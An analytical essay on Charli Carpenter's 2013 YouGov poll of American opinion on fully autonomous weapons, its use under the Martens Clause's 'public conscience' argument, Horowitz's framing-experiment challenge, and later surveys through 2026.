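# Charli Carpenter's 2013 poll on autonomous weapons and account of how campaigners took up the issue

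## Why public opinion on autonomous weapons became a legal question

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making the decision. In May 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about such weapons, and a majority opposed them. The poll grew out of a legal argument by opponents of autonomous weapons, who had begun to cite a passage on "the public conscience" in the Hague Conventions, treaties of 1899 and 1907 on the conduct of war. Carpenter's 2014 book *"Lost" Causes* explains why advocacy groups take up some issues and pass over others, and autonomous weapons are one of its cases.

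On 23 April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to press for a treaty against autonomous weapons. YouGov ran Carpenter's questions from 10 to 12 May. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted when the campaign began that Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was due to present a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the Human Rights Council session that opened on 27 May. Heyns called for national moratoria. In November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework in Geneva.

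### Drones, ship defences and fully autonomous weapons

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) compared this definition with the one used by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote the article to rebut the case for a ban.

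Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by the role a person plays in choosing and attacking targets. With a human *in* the loop, a person must direct the machine to a target and order the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine picks and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine picks and attacks targets without human involvement.

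Drones dominated the public argument about military robots in 2013, so people easily confused them with autonomous weapons. But an armed Predator drone has a human in the loop, since a remote crew decides when to fire its Hellfire missile. Replying to readers of *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a post on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter wrote that the problem with drones was how governments used them, whereas campaigners objected to autonomous weapons as such.

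Older automatic defences are harder to classify. The US Navy's Phalanx gun protects warships against incoming missiles. Sailors program it with parameters such as speed and altitude, and it can then fire at whatever matches them. Human Rights Watch left systems of this kind out of its 2012 case against autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's definition includes machines that a human only supervises, so Schmitt counted the Patriot and Aegis missile defences as autonomous, though American forces had operated both for years. Human Rights Watch has since changed its position slightly. In 2012 it wrote of future weapons, but its current topic page, *Killer Robots*, acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, within limits on their type, duration and area of use. The Phalanx differs from the weapon that campaigners feared largely because its task is narrow, as it shoots at missiles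 close to one ship by a fixed rule.

In 2013 the United States fielded no weapon with the human fully out of the loop, and Schmitt wrote that none had "even left the drawing board". People polled about such weapons therefore had to imagine them.

### *Losing Humanity*

*Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* brought the public conscience into the debate. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the 50-page report on 19 November 2012. In a release that day, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively.

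Most of the report concerned the safety of civilians. The laws of war require attackers to tell fighters from civilians (the rule of distinction) and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain (the rule of proportionality). Human Rights Watch argued that a machine could obey neither rule. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, for instance, a soldier has to read the person's intentions, which the organisation thought no robot could do. It also argued that robots would lack compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing when the law does not. And if a machine killed unlawfully, Human Rights Watch saw no fair way to hold anyone responsible, so the law would be a weaker deterrent.

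Schmitt answered by distinguishing weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons used unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a civilian with a rifle. On this view, a robot is not illegal just because it cannot recognise civilians. But an operator who sends it into an area where civilians and fighters mix commits a war crime, as does a commander who orders the attack or knowingly lets it happen. This is a good reply where someone has been reckless, but it helps less where a commander deploys a machine with due care and it kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw. Schmitt also thought a ban premature because states would give up weapons that might harm fewer civilians than their existing ones.

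Much of this dispute depends on what future machines will be able to do. On the day the report came out, a reader commenting on a Duck of Minerva post told Carpenter that the report was full of unsupported assertions about what machines cannot do, and warned that a movement based on them would get stuck in debates about the limits of AI. Carpenter replied that Human Rights Watch had chosen the argument most likely to persuade governments and humanitarian lawyers, and that campaigners often change their arguments as they go.

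But *Losing Humanity* also contained an argument that did not depend on how well the machines performed. Human Rights Watch wrote that experts and laypeople held a range of strong views, that there was no consensus, and that many people found the idea of machines killing without supervision "shocking and unacceptable". It said states should take those people's perspective into account when they work out what the public conscience requires. It concluded cautiously that the weapons "might contravene the Martens Clause", though by 2018 it argued that they would. Carpenter pointed out in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* that the evidence for widespread shock was anecdotal.

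### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. According to Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, the delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted the right to execute them, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. To cover the gap, Martens proposed a declaration that, until states had a more complete code, people caught up in war would remain protected by principles of international law that come from established usage and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience".

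States repeated versions of the Martens Clause in the Hague Convention of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the two Additional Protocols of 1977, where the phrase became "the dictates of public conscience". For Additional Protocol I, they moved the clause from the draft preamble into the body of the treaty.

Nobody has settled what it does. The philosopher Rob Sparrow, writing on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2017), grouped the interpretations as narrow, moderate and broad:

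- On the narrow reading, which powerful states have tended to prefer, the clause only reminds states that customary law (the rules that grow out of their consistent practice) still binds them where a treaty is silent.
- On the moderate reading, lawyers may use the clause to interpret existing treaties, but it cannot prohibit anything by itself.
- On the broad reading, humanity and the public conscience are sources of law in their own right, so a weapon could be illegal although no treaty or custom mentions it.

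Ticehurst describes another position between the extremes, that under the Martens Clause something is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Sparrow thinks the argument against autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* depends on the broad reading of the clause.

The International Court of Justice had a chance to choose among these interpretations of the Martens clause in 1996, when it gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the clause was redundant because it was meant to apply only until there was a complete code of the laws of war, which the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied. Britain accepted that the absence of a prohibition does not by itself make a weapon lawful, but insisted that anyone who calls a weapon illegal must point to a rule of customary law. The court affirmed that the clause was part of customary law and praised it as an effective answer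 to fast-changing military technology, but did not explain how to apply it.

Judge Shahabuddeen went further in a dissent. He argued that if the clause merely reminds states of rules that exist elsewhere, it is hard to see what rule of conduct it lays down. He also pointed out that in 1899 the Belgian delegate objected to certain draft provisions, then voted for them once the conference adopted Martens's declaration, apparently because the declaration supplied the protection they lacked.

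Those are serious points in favour of the broad reading, and the clause's plain wording also supports it, but the reading is hard to apply. The international lawyer Christopher Greenwood, whom Ticehurst quotes, thought the public conscience "too vague a concept" to be the basis for a separate rule and noted that the idea had attracted little support. The Lieber Institute's later commentary, *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, observes that those who treat the clause as a rule in itself seldom make clear what the rule requires.

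### Why campaigners wanted the evidence and lawyers could do without it

States make international law by signing treaties or by acting over time as if a rule bound them, and a state that refuses to do either can usually stay outside the rule. In its submission to the court in the nuclear weapons case, the United States argued that no custom on such weapons could arise over the objection of the nuclear powers. Ticehurst concluded that states which own a weapon can prevent a prohibition on it, and valued the Martens Clause as a way for small states and ordinary people to influence the law. Opponents of autonomous weapons faced the same obstacle in 2013, since the countries able to build them were among those whose consent a ban would need. Unlike campaigners against landmines, they also had no victims to point to. But public revulsion already existed, and Millar and Moon argue in *How to Engage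 the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the clause was meant to give the public a say in just this kind of case.

Schmitt would have settled the argument without considering public opinion. The Martens Clause applies, by its own terms, to cases that treaties do not cover. By 2013 a great deal of treaty law covered weapons in general, and customary rules had multiplied since 1899, so he rated the chance that a weapon could satisfy all of them and still violate the clause as "exceptionally low". In his view, general rules on indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering already covered autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in its 2018 report, took the clause to apply wherever no *specific* treaty law exists on a topic, and states had no treaty on autonomous weapons.

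A lawyer who agreed with Human Rights Watch about the Martens Clause could still doubt that a poll was useful. Judge Shahabuddeen, who gave the clause as much force as anyone in the nuclear case, held that the court should look for the public conscience in authoritative sources, and he cited United Nations General Assembly resolutions, which are voted on by governments. The Pacific state of Nauru proposed including declarations by qualified people outside government, such as a 1989 statement by an international association of lawyers, but even that is far from polling 1,000 members of the public.

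A reader made much the same objection to Carpenter in June 2013, under another post on Duck of Minerva, and preferred *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law obliges them, to public opinion. Carpenter answered that the drafters had probably meant the humane impulses of the masses to check calculating elites, but admitted to not being a historian of the period. Ticehurst's account of 1899 lends this little support, since it presents the clause as a way to get quarrelling governments past a deadlock and gives popular feeling no role. The broad reading could be right even if Carpenter's history is wrong, but the step from "public conscience" to "what the public feels" still needs some defence, apart from the dispute over whether surveys can measure a conscience.

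Public opinion also had a political use, which was less open to lawyers' objections. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch described this use in February 2013, saying that activism "tells policy makers that the public would be horrified" if they let a feared outcome happen.

### The charge of scaremongering

Malinowski was defending an email in which Human Rights Watch asked supporters to sign a petition to President Obama. The organisation used the subject line "Stop Killer Robots" and warned that such a machine might not understand that a child with a toy gun is no threat. Wittes (2013), in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, printed the email on the national security site Lawfare and called the campaign's rhetoric extreme. Malinowski conceded that the language was over-simplified but said that large organisations must sometimes simplify when they seek grassroots support.

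Gregory McNeal, a contributor to Forbes, argued that the problem went beyond one appeal. In an article that Wittes (2013) excerpted at length in *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"*, he accused Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics" on a subject that Malinowski himself had called highly complex. He cited a video called "Pull the Plug on Killer Robots", in which the organisation's staff experts used the same phrases, and an article by Steve Goose, who directed its arms division, that repeatedly used "killer robots". IEEE Spectrum's *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots* similarly called the term deliberately deceptive, because "killer" suggests a motive and robots have none.

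McNeal's examples show that the phrase was central to the campaign, but not whether it frightened people who would otherwise have been calm. That question mattered for the legal argument as well as for whether the campaign's language was fair. If the label was causing people's horror, their reaction was poor evidence of what the public conscience requires.

Carpenter, a specialist in advocacy movements, had followed the debate over autonomous weapons since 2007 but was, by Carpenter's own account, "new to survey research". In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter recalled running the poll to find out whether revulsion was as widespread as Human Rights Watch claimed. To address McNeal's charge, Carpenter had YouGov vary the wording so that only some respondents read about "killer robots". Carpenter presented the results at the Geneva talks of May 2014 as a consultant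 to Article 36, an organisation associated with the coalition. Writing afterwards on the politics site Good Authority, Carpenter disclaimed any position on the value of the Martens Clause.

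## What the 2013 poll asked, what it found and how Carpenter read it

Carpenter placed two questions on YouGov's Omnibus, an online survey that combines questions from many clients, and 1,000 American adults answered them. A University of Massachusetts press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), called them a random sample, which is not quite right because YouGov uses a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. From those who respond, it picks a set that resembles the population on chosen traits, a procedure called matching. For a different YouGov poll, on American foreign policy, the company interviewed 1,056 people, matched them down to 1,000 and then weighted the answers to fit known population figures (Valentino 2017, *poll responses by party ID*). *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) lists eleven matching traits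 for the autonomous weapons poll, including education, party, political interest and military status.

Carpenter gave the margin of error as 3.6 percentage points. A truly random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of 3.1 points, and the extra half point probably allows for weighting. A margin of error measures only chance variation in who is sampled. It doesn't account for the possibility that people who join online panels think differently about robots from people of the same age, education and politics who don't join.

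### The questions and the answers

Respondents first read that humans pilot drones remotely, but that several nations are developing robotic weapons able to make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". Carpenter then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons in war. Next they read that some non-profit citizen groups had launched a campaign for a global treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life, and Carpenter asked how strongly they would support or oppose it. Respondents could also explain their views in their own words.

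| Answer | Using the weapons in war | The ban campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

In the poll, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% favoured them, while 53% supported the campaign against them and 19% opposed it. Allowing for sampling error, opposition to the weapons was between 51% and 59%, still a majority. Support for the campaign could have been slightly under half, though its supporters outnumbered its opponents by nearly three to one.

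Carpenter's first post on the results, on Duck of Minerva, understates support for the weapons in one sentence. Carpenter wrote that "of those who did not outright oppose" the weapons, only 10% strongly favoured them. The 10% is a share of the whole sample. Among people who did not oppose the weapons, about 23% strongly favoured them.

Carpenter asked about a trend toward *using* the weapons, but the press release reported that 55% opposed their *development*. A person could want the United States to develop such weapons to guard against a rival and still dislike the idea of armies using them. Carpenter also did not specify whose weapons the question was about. Since respondents had read that "several nations" were developing them, someone who opposed the trend might have been thinking of Russian or Chinese weapons.

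The question about the campaign was probably easier to agree with than the one about opposing the weapons. Keeping a human involved in *all* decisions to take life is a broader and more appealing aim than banning one class of weapon, and respondents read nothing about a treaty's possible drawbacks. Among people who gave an opinion, 68% opposed the weapons and 74% supported the campaign.

Still, Carpenter avoided a fault that Millar and Moon found in most polls on military robots of the time. Pollsters had asked Americans whether they approved of drone strikes on terrorist suspects, and people could answer from their feelings about terrorists without thinking about drones. Carpenter did not tie the weapons to a particular mission or enemy, and Millar and Moon judged the survey well designed. The choice was deliberate. Carpenter later recalled on Duck of Minerva that YouGov's consultant had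 advised against steering respondents before asking for their opinion.

### The test of the "killer robots" label

To test the charge that campaigners were frightening people with a name, Carpenter randomly split the sample into two groups of 500. In the question about the weapons, one group read "robotic weapons" and the other "lethal robots". In the question about the treaty, one group read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and the other about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and that the small difference was within the survey's margin of error.

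Carpenter's result is compatible with a label that changes the mind of one person in twenty, because the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. With 500 people in each half and about 55% of them opposed, the standard error of the difference between the halves is the square root of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500, or 3.1 points. Statisticians would normally rule out chance only if the gap exceeded 1.96 times that, or about 6 points, and weighting raises the threshold to about 7. An experiment like this would miss even a true effect of 7 points roughly half the time.

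That is still enough to answer the strong form of the charge. Even if "lethal robots" had raised opposition by a full 7 points, between 51% and 52% of the people who read the drier wording would have opposed the weapons.

But the test was weak. Respondents who read "lethal robots" had read "robotic weapons" one sentence earlier. Nobody saw the words "killer robots" until the question about the treaty, after they had given their view of the weapons. Millar and Moon did not find the null result surprising, because "killer" was easy to miss in the campaign's name and "lethal" can be a neutral word, as in "lethal dose". McNeal's charge, in any case, was about emails, articles and a video, and changing two words cannot reproduce their combined effect.

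A reader of the post had the opposite worry, that the name would remind people of the Terminator films and make a serious subject look silly. Carpenter replied that the experiment was partly meant to find out which effect the name had, and that it showed little of either. The average effect could also be near zero if the name alarmed some people and amused others. Carpenter studied the influence of science fiction in a later experiment, described on Good Authority. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to interest the media.

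### Education, news and "not sure"

In the first post, Carpenter wrote that opposition was concentrated among "the highly-educated, the well-informed, and the military". "Well-informed" is a generous description, because Carpenter did not test what anyone knew about autonomous weapons. The press release describes this group as the people most likely to follow the news, and Carpenter's 2014 essay for Good Authority describes them as people interested in "news and public affairs".

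People who follow the news are also more likely to have an opinion when a pollster asks for one, and that alone could produce the pattern. In the whole sample, 81% gave an opinion and 55% opposed the weapons, so 68% of those with an opinion were opposed. If only 5% of keen news followers were unsure and the rest divided in the same proportions as the whole sample, between 64% and 65% of keen news followers would be opposed. That is over nine points above the national figure, even though news followers with an opinion would be no more likely to oppose the weapons than other Americans with one. Support would also be higher, at about 30% compared with 26% nationally.

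Carpenter found that men were slightly more likely to oppose the weapons, and that women were more likely to say they did not know enough to hold a strong opinion. Men's higher opposition may therefore reflect fewer undecided answers rather than greater dislike of the weapons. Comparing the ratio of opponents to supporters in each group would show whether one group dislikes the weapons more, but Carpenter's written account compares levels of opposition.

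Chance also affects these comparisons more, because the groups are smaller. In YouGov's *Funding for space exploration* (2013), another poll of 1,000 Americans, the smaller groups in one breakdown had between 94 and 225 members, which means margins of error of roughly 6 to 10 points.

Carpenter used this finding to answer a reader on Duck of Minerva who objected that the public is often badly informed. Carpenter replied that if education, income and interest in the news are signs of belonging to an elite, the elite was even more concerned than the wider public. If that difference was real, it may be because news followers had thought harder about the subject, or because they had seen coverage of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had launched less than three weeks before the poll. In the second case, some of their opposition came from the campaign.

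### The military respondents

According to the press release, 73% of active-duty personnel opposed the weapons, as did 63% of veterans and 62% of people with family in the military. Strong opposition was 65% among active-duty personnel and 50% among veterans. Carpenter thought this important because the most common reason for favouring the weapons was to protect the troops.

The active-duty figure almost certainly comes from very few people. About 1.4 million of some 240 million American adults were on active duty in 2013, so a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the population would include about six. YouGov matched on military status, so there is little reason to expect many more. Even with 20 active-duty respondents, the margin of error would be about 19 points and the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 92%, a range that just includes the 55% for the whole sample. With 50, the margin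 would fall to about 12 points, and the difference from other Americans would be fairly clear.

Pollsters who want soldiers' views usually have to recruit soldiers specially. For a 2024 survey from Carpenter's university, Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality*, researchers working with YouGov questioned 750 active-duty troops and veterans, as well as 750 members of the general population.

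Veterans and military families are far more numerous, but fewer "not sure" answers could explain their figures. If 7% of veterans were unsure and the rest split as the country did, 63% of veterans would oppose the weapons. The same split would produce the 62% for military families if 9% were unsure. Both assumptions are plausible, at least for veterans, most of whom are men. The active-duty figure is too high to explain this way, since the national split would give only 68% opposition even if nobody were unsure.

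The poll therefore provides no evidence that people close to the military supported the weapons more than other Americans did, which is a problem for anyone who defends the weapons on the troops' behalf. It is uncertain whether people close to the military were more opposed.

Carpenter also concluded, in openDemocracy, that supporters of the weapons would defer to the military's feelings about them. She based this on comments from people who opposed the ban campaign, many of whom thought that only the military should make such decisions. One wrote, "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person." This respondent seems annoyed with activists and might well leave the choice to commanders, but the comment is weak evidence that he or she would stop supporting the weapons on learning that soldiers disliked them.

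### What respondents wrote

Carpenter began by sorting about 500 of the written explanations, half of the total, into categories and counting them. In this first half, the most common objection to the weapons was that machines cannot judge a situation as well as humans can. Many opponents mentioned accountability, human empathy or the risk of error, and a good number called the idea frightening or repulsive. Carpenter called the main theme "human nationalism", the belief that only humans should perform certain acts, whatever machines can do.

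For the Geneva meeting of May 2014, Carpenter reviewed the categories to separate humanitarian reasons from self-interested ones. Three of the four most common labels for opponents' answers were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". One opponent wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Some had practical worries, such as terrorists hacking the weapons or a future tyrant turning them on Americans, and a very small number feared a robot uprising. Supporters wrote mostly about protecting American troops. Few of them mentioned foreign civilians, and hardly anyone suggested that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, which is an argument some experts make for the weapons.

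These answers support Carpenter's conclusion that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". Carpenter had asked a plain question, and opponents outnumbered supporters by two to one whichever label they read. That result is harder to attribute to films or a passing mood than a bare majority would be. Opponents mostly gave moral reasons, in language close to that of the Martens Clause. Supporters cited the safety of soldiers, but the soldiers in the sample did not side with them. Many of the 18% who ticked "not sure" also sounded wary in their written answers, including one who wrote, "It sounds like something I would oppose."

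The written answers are good evidence that many opponents had moral reasons and that few were thinking of robot uprisings. They are weaker evidence of a settled moral objection to the weapons themselves. One opponent wrote, "Robots can't understand what they're doing". This is a claim about what machines can do, and someone who objects for that reason might accept a machine that performed well enough, while someone who thinks only humans should decide to kill would not. A label like "humanity" covers both objections, but only the second supports a permanent ban.

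Carpenter's division between humanitarian and self-interested reasons is also debatable. Supporters who wanted to keep soldiers alive also cared about human lives. Carpenter counted their reason as national self-interest because they thought only of their own side's lives, but opponents who feared that a tyrant would use the weapons against Americans were just as concerned with their own side.

Carpenter's treatment of the unsure is harder to defend. She argued that the headline figures might understate opposition, because most of the unsure and many of those "somewhat" in favour expressed serious reservations in their comments. The same reasoning should apply to the "somewhat opposed", some of whom may have written that they could accept the weapons under certain conditions, but Carpenter did not report checking for this. People who feel uneasy may also be more likely to comment than people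 with no feelings on the subject. Michael Horowitz, in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), cautioned that open-ended answers can be unstable when opinions are unformed.

In 2013 Carpenter gave two caveats about the results. The poll covered only Americans, whereas the diplomats who wrote of the public conscience had probably meant world opinion. The sorting of answers was also preliminary, so the results might change as the work went on. In 2016 Carpenter still called the study "very preliminary".

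### How campaigners used the poll

Carpenter drew on the results in a 2013 article for Foreign Affairs. In a summary on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter wrote that both sides of the debate had "more speculation than facts", since nobody had data on how the weapons would perform. Carpenter saw the debate as turning on two questions: who should bear the burden of proof while the technology was uncertain, and whether handing life-and-death decisions to machines violated some deeper moral principle. Carpenter judged that opponents of the weapons had the stronger case on both, and described the survey as the basis of this argument. The survey is relevant to the moral question because it showed that many Americans felt such a principle was at stake. It is less useful for settling who bears the burden of proof in international law, for which Carpenter also appealed to precedent.

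The poll was sometimes cited without its caveats. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed the article on its website under *Beware the Killer Robots* and described the poll as "confirming concern among the US public". Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the coalition, cited the poll in *US killer robot policy* (2013), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that the closer people were to the military, from family members to veterans to serving troops, the more likely they were to oppose the weapons strongly. Total opposition among military families and veterans differed by one point, so such a trend depends on the handful of active-duty respondents.

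Carpenter spoke in Geneva as Article 36's consultant on 15 May 2014, on a lunchtime panel called "Ethical and Moral Concerns", according to the programme from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), which ran the event. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) lists Carpenter among the coalition's 40 delegates and records that each of its four side events drew more than 100 people, with dozens of governments represented. The poll's questions and totals had been public for almost a year by then, so the consultancy is no reason to doubt them. But Carpenter had re-sorted the written answers for this panel, so the consultancy is a better reason to want a second opinion on those.

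## Whether the opposition is firm: Horowitz's challenge and later surveys

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that Carpenter had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons but doubted that it would hold once politicians and campaigners started arguing about particular uses. He tested this in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) with a framing experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read different descriptions of an issue before giving their opinion.

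Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Such a sample is a poor guide to what share of Americans hold a view, but it can still show whether a description changes people's answers, because respondents are randomly assigned the description they read. In the group given no added description, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% favoured them and 15% were unsure.

Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and some read that they were not. Support rose significantly when the description made the weapons seem more necessary. It also rose when people heard that other countries were developing them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report on a talk by Horowitz in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. Horowitz said that moral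 qualms "go away" in that case.

Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. He reasoned that if a sentence or two of description can raise support that much, opinion is still malleable, and it is too early to cite public opposition as evidence that the weapons offend the public conscience.

### The exchange with Carpenter

Replying on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter first objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz's descriptions presented disputed claims about the weapons as facts. Carpenter compared them to polls that ask people to assume that torture works. Such questions persuade some respondents to accept torture, but most Americans still opposed it throughout the Bush administration. In Carpenter's view, the experiment measured how many people would set a moral belief aside for practical reasons, which does not show that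 they lacked the belief.

Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so they may form an opinion only when a pollster asks. A plain question records that first reaction, while an experiment shows how it might change as people hear more. He also denied that Carpenter's question was neutral, because it mixed feelings about autonomy with feelings about weapons, so a pacifist who dislikes every weapon would count as an opponent of autonomous ones.

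Carpenter's second objection was that Horowitz had tested only descriptions that favoured the weapons. He had left out malfunctions and civilian deaths, although respondents in 2013 had raised such worries themselves. Horowitz replied that this was the harder test. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so he wanted to know whether good news about them would change anyone's mind, and he expected bad news to increase opposition. That is a fair reason for the design, but the experiment showed only that opposition can fall when people hear one side, and in a public debate they would hear both.

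Carpenter supported this objection with a comparison to nuclear weapons, but the comparison partly undermined it. Carpenter wrote that the study which had inspired Horowitz, by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, had not measured how civilian deaths affect support for a nuclear strike, but a reader pointed out that it had. In one scenario, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional strike to destroy its target but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it. Describing the moral harm a weapon would do therefore doesn't always bring people back to opposing it.

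Finally, Carpenter argued that Horowitz's baseline confirmed the 2013 result, since more people opposed the weapons than favoured them. Horowitz agreed, and thought the similarity made his convenience sample more credible. Carpenter added that 50% of respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading the favourable descriptions. That figure is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's findings that only 48% opposed the weapons at all in the baseline and that the descriptions made people more favourable.

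By the end, Carpenter and Horowitz agreed that Americans leaned against the weapons when nobody prompted them, that elites could shift public opinion, and that a poll captures at most part of the public conscience. Carpenter conceded in a comment that it might be too early to invoke the Martens Clause, because nobody had good data from the rest of the world, but denied that Horowitz's experiment was a reason to think so.

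Carpenter and Horowitz still disagreed about what a conscience is. Carpenter defined it as people's sense of what is moral as opposed to expedient, and argued that Horowitz had asked respondents "to turn their consciences off" for the length of a survey. In a longer version of his reply on Duck of Minerva, Horowitz pointed out that people can reach a moral view by weighing consequences, and that the clause doesn't rule this out.

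Many of the written answers from 2013 complained of machines' poor judgement, which gives Horowitz some support here. If someone drops that complaint on learning that a machine judges well, their conscience has responded to a relevant fact. This is harder to say of someone who changes their mind because the weapons would protect American soldiers, since that reason doesn't concern the people the weapons would kill.

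If conscience is a judgement that survives argument, the best test is a survey that gives people the arguments on both sides. The University of Maryland ran one from 30 July to 7 August 2025, asking 1,202 adults about a treaty banning the development of autonomous weapons. The results are in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts from each side checked the material. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that enemies might build them anyway. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for a treaty convincing, including that the weapons might get out of control. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty, down from 81% in March 2024.

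Support for a ban therefore survived the kind of argument Horowitz had tested, at least when people also heard the other side. It is less clear whether people oppose the weapons themselves, because a treaty would also bind America's rivals. Someone can support a treaty and still want the United States to build autonomous weapons if there isn't one.

### Opposition from 2017 to 2026

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned its own surveys from the polling company Ipsos. In January 2017, 56% of respondents across 23 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 24% did not. In December 2018, across 26 countries, 61% opposed it and 22% supported it. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". The three added countries don't explain the rise, because their average was also about 61%. Another survey in 2020 found about 61% opposed.

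The national figures were much less steady. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey in under two years, and fell by 10 in Russia. Settled moral beliefs seldom change that fast, so either many people did not have firm opinions or the samples differed. In the United States, opposition rose by 7 points, from only about 45% in 2017 to 52%.

The main American polls of 2025 and 2026 found different levels of opposition to AI weapons, but they also asked different questions. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48% of them opposed developing "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" and 39% were in favour. Ten months later, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults whether AI weapons should ever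 be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life in war. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 57% said no and 29% said yes.

| Date | Subject of the question | Opposed | In favour | Opposed, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Using the weapons in war | 55% | 26% | 68% |
| Published 2016 | Horowitz's baseline | 48% | 38% | 56% |
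| April–May 2025 | Developing the weapons | 48% | 39% | 55% |
| March 2026 | Letting the weapons decide alone to kill | 57% | 29% | 66% |

The wording of the questions explains these figures better than a change of opinion over time. Horowitz described his results as showing support for *developing* the weapons, and his baseline is almost the same as Gallup's nine years later. Carpenter asked about *using* them, and her 2013 result is close to the one from March 2026.

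A survey from February 2026 supports this explanation. Morning Consult conducted it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The survey asked 1,976 adults what the United States should do about AI-controlled weapons. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, while 49% wanted to research them without deploying them and 13% opposed even research. It also found that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

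Both 2026 polls took place during a public dispute over autonomous weapons. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the company labelled a "supply chain risk", as Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes. The ITIF survey took place two days before that decision and the other poll about a week after it.

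The publicity could have raised opposition for a while, but in the ITIF survey 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12% had heard a lot. A bigger worry is that the March poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for limits on military AI. In *New Poll*, the group's announcement of the results, Rocco (2026) notes that its president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Just before the question about machines deciding to kill, 75% of respondents had agreed that lethal decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment". At least 4% of the sample must have agreed with both statements, so some people were probably answering carelessly or agreeing with whatever they read.

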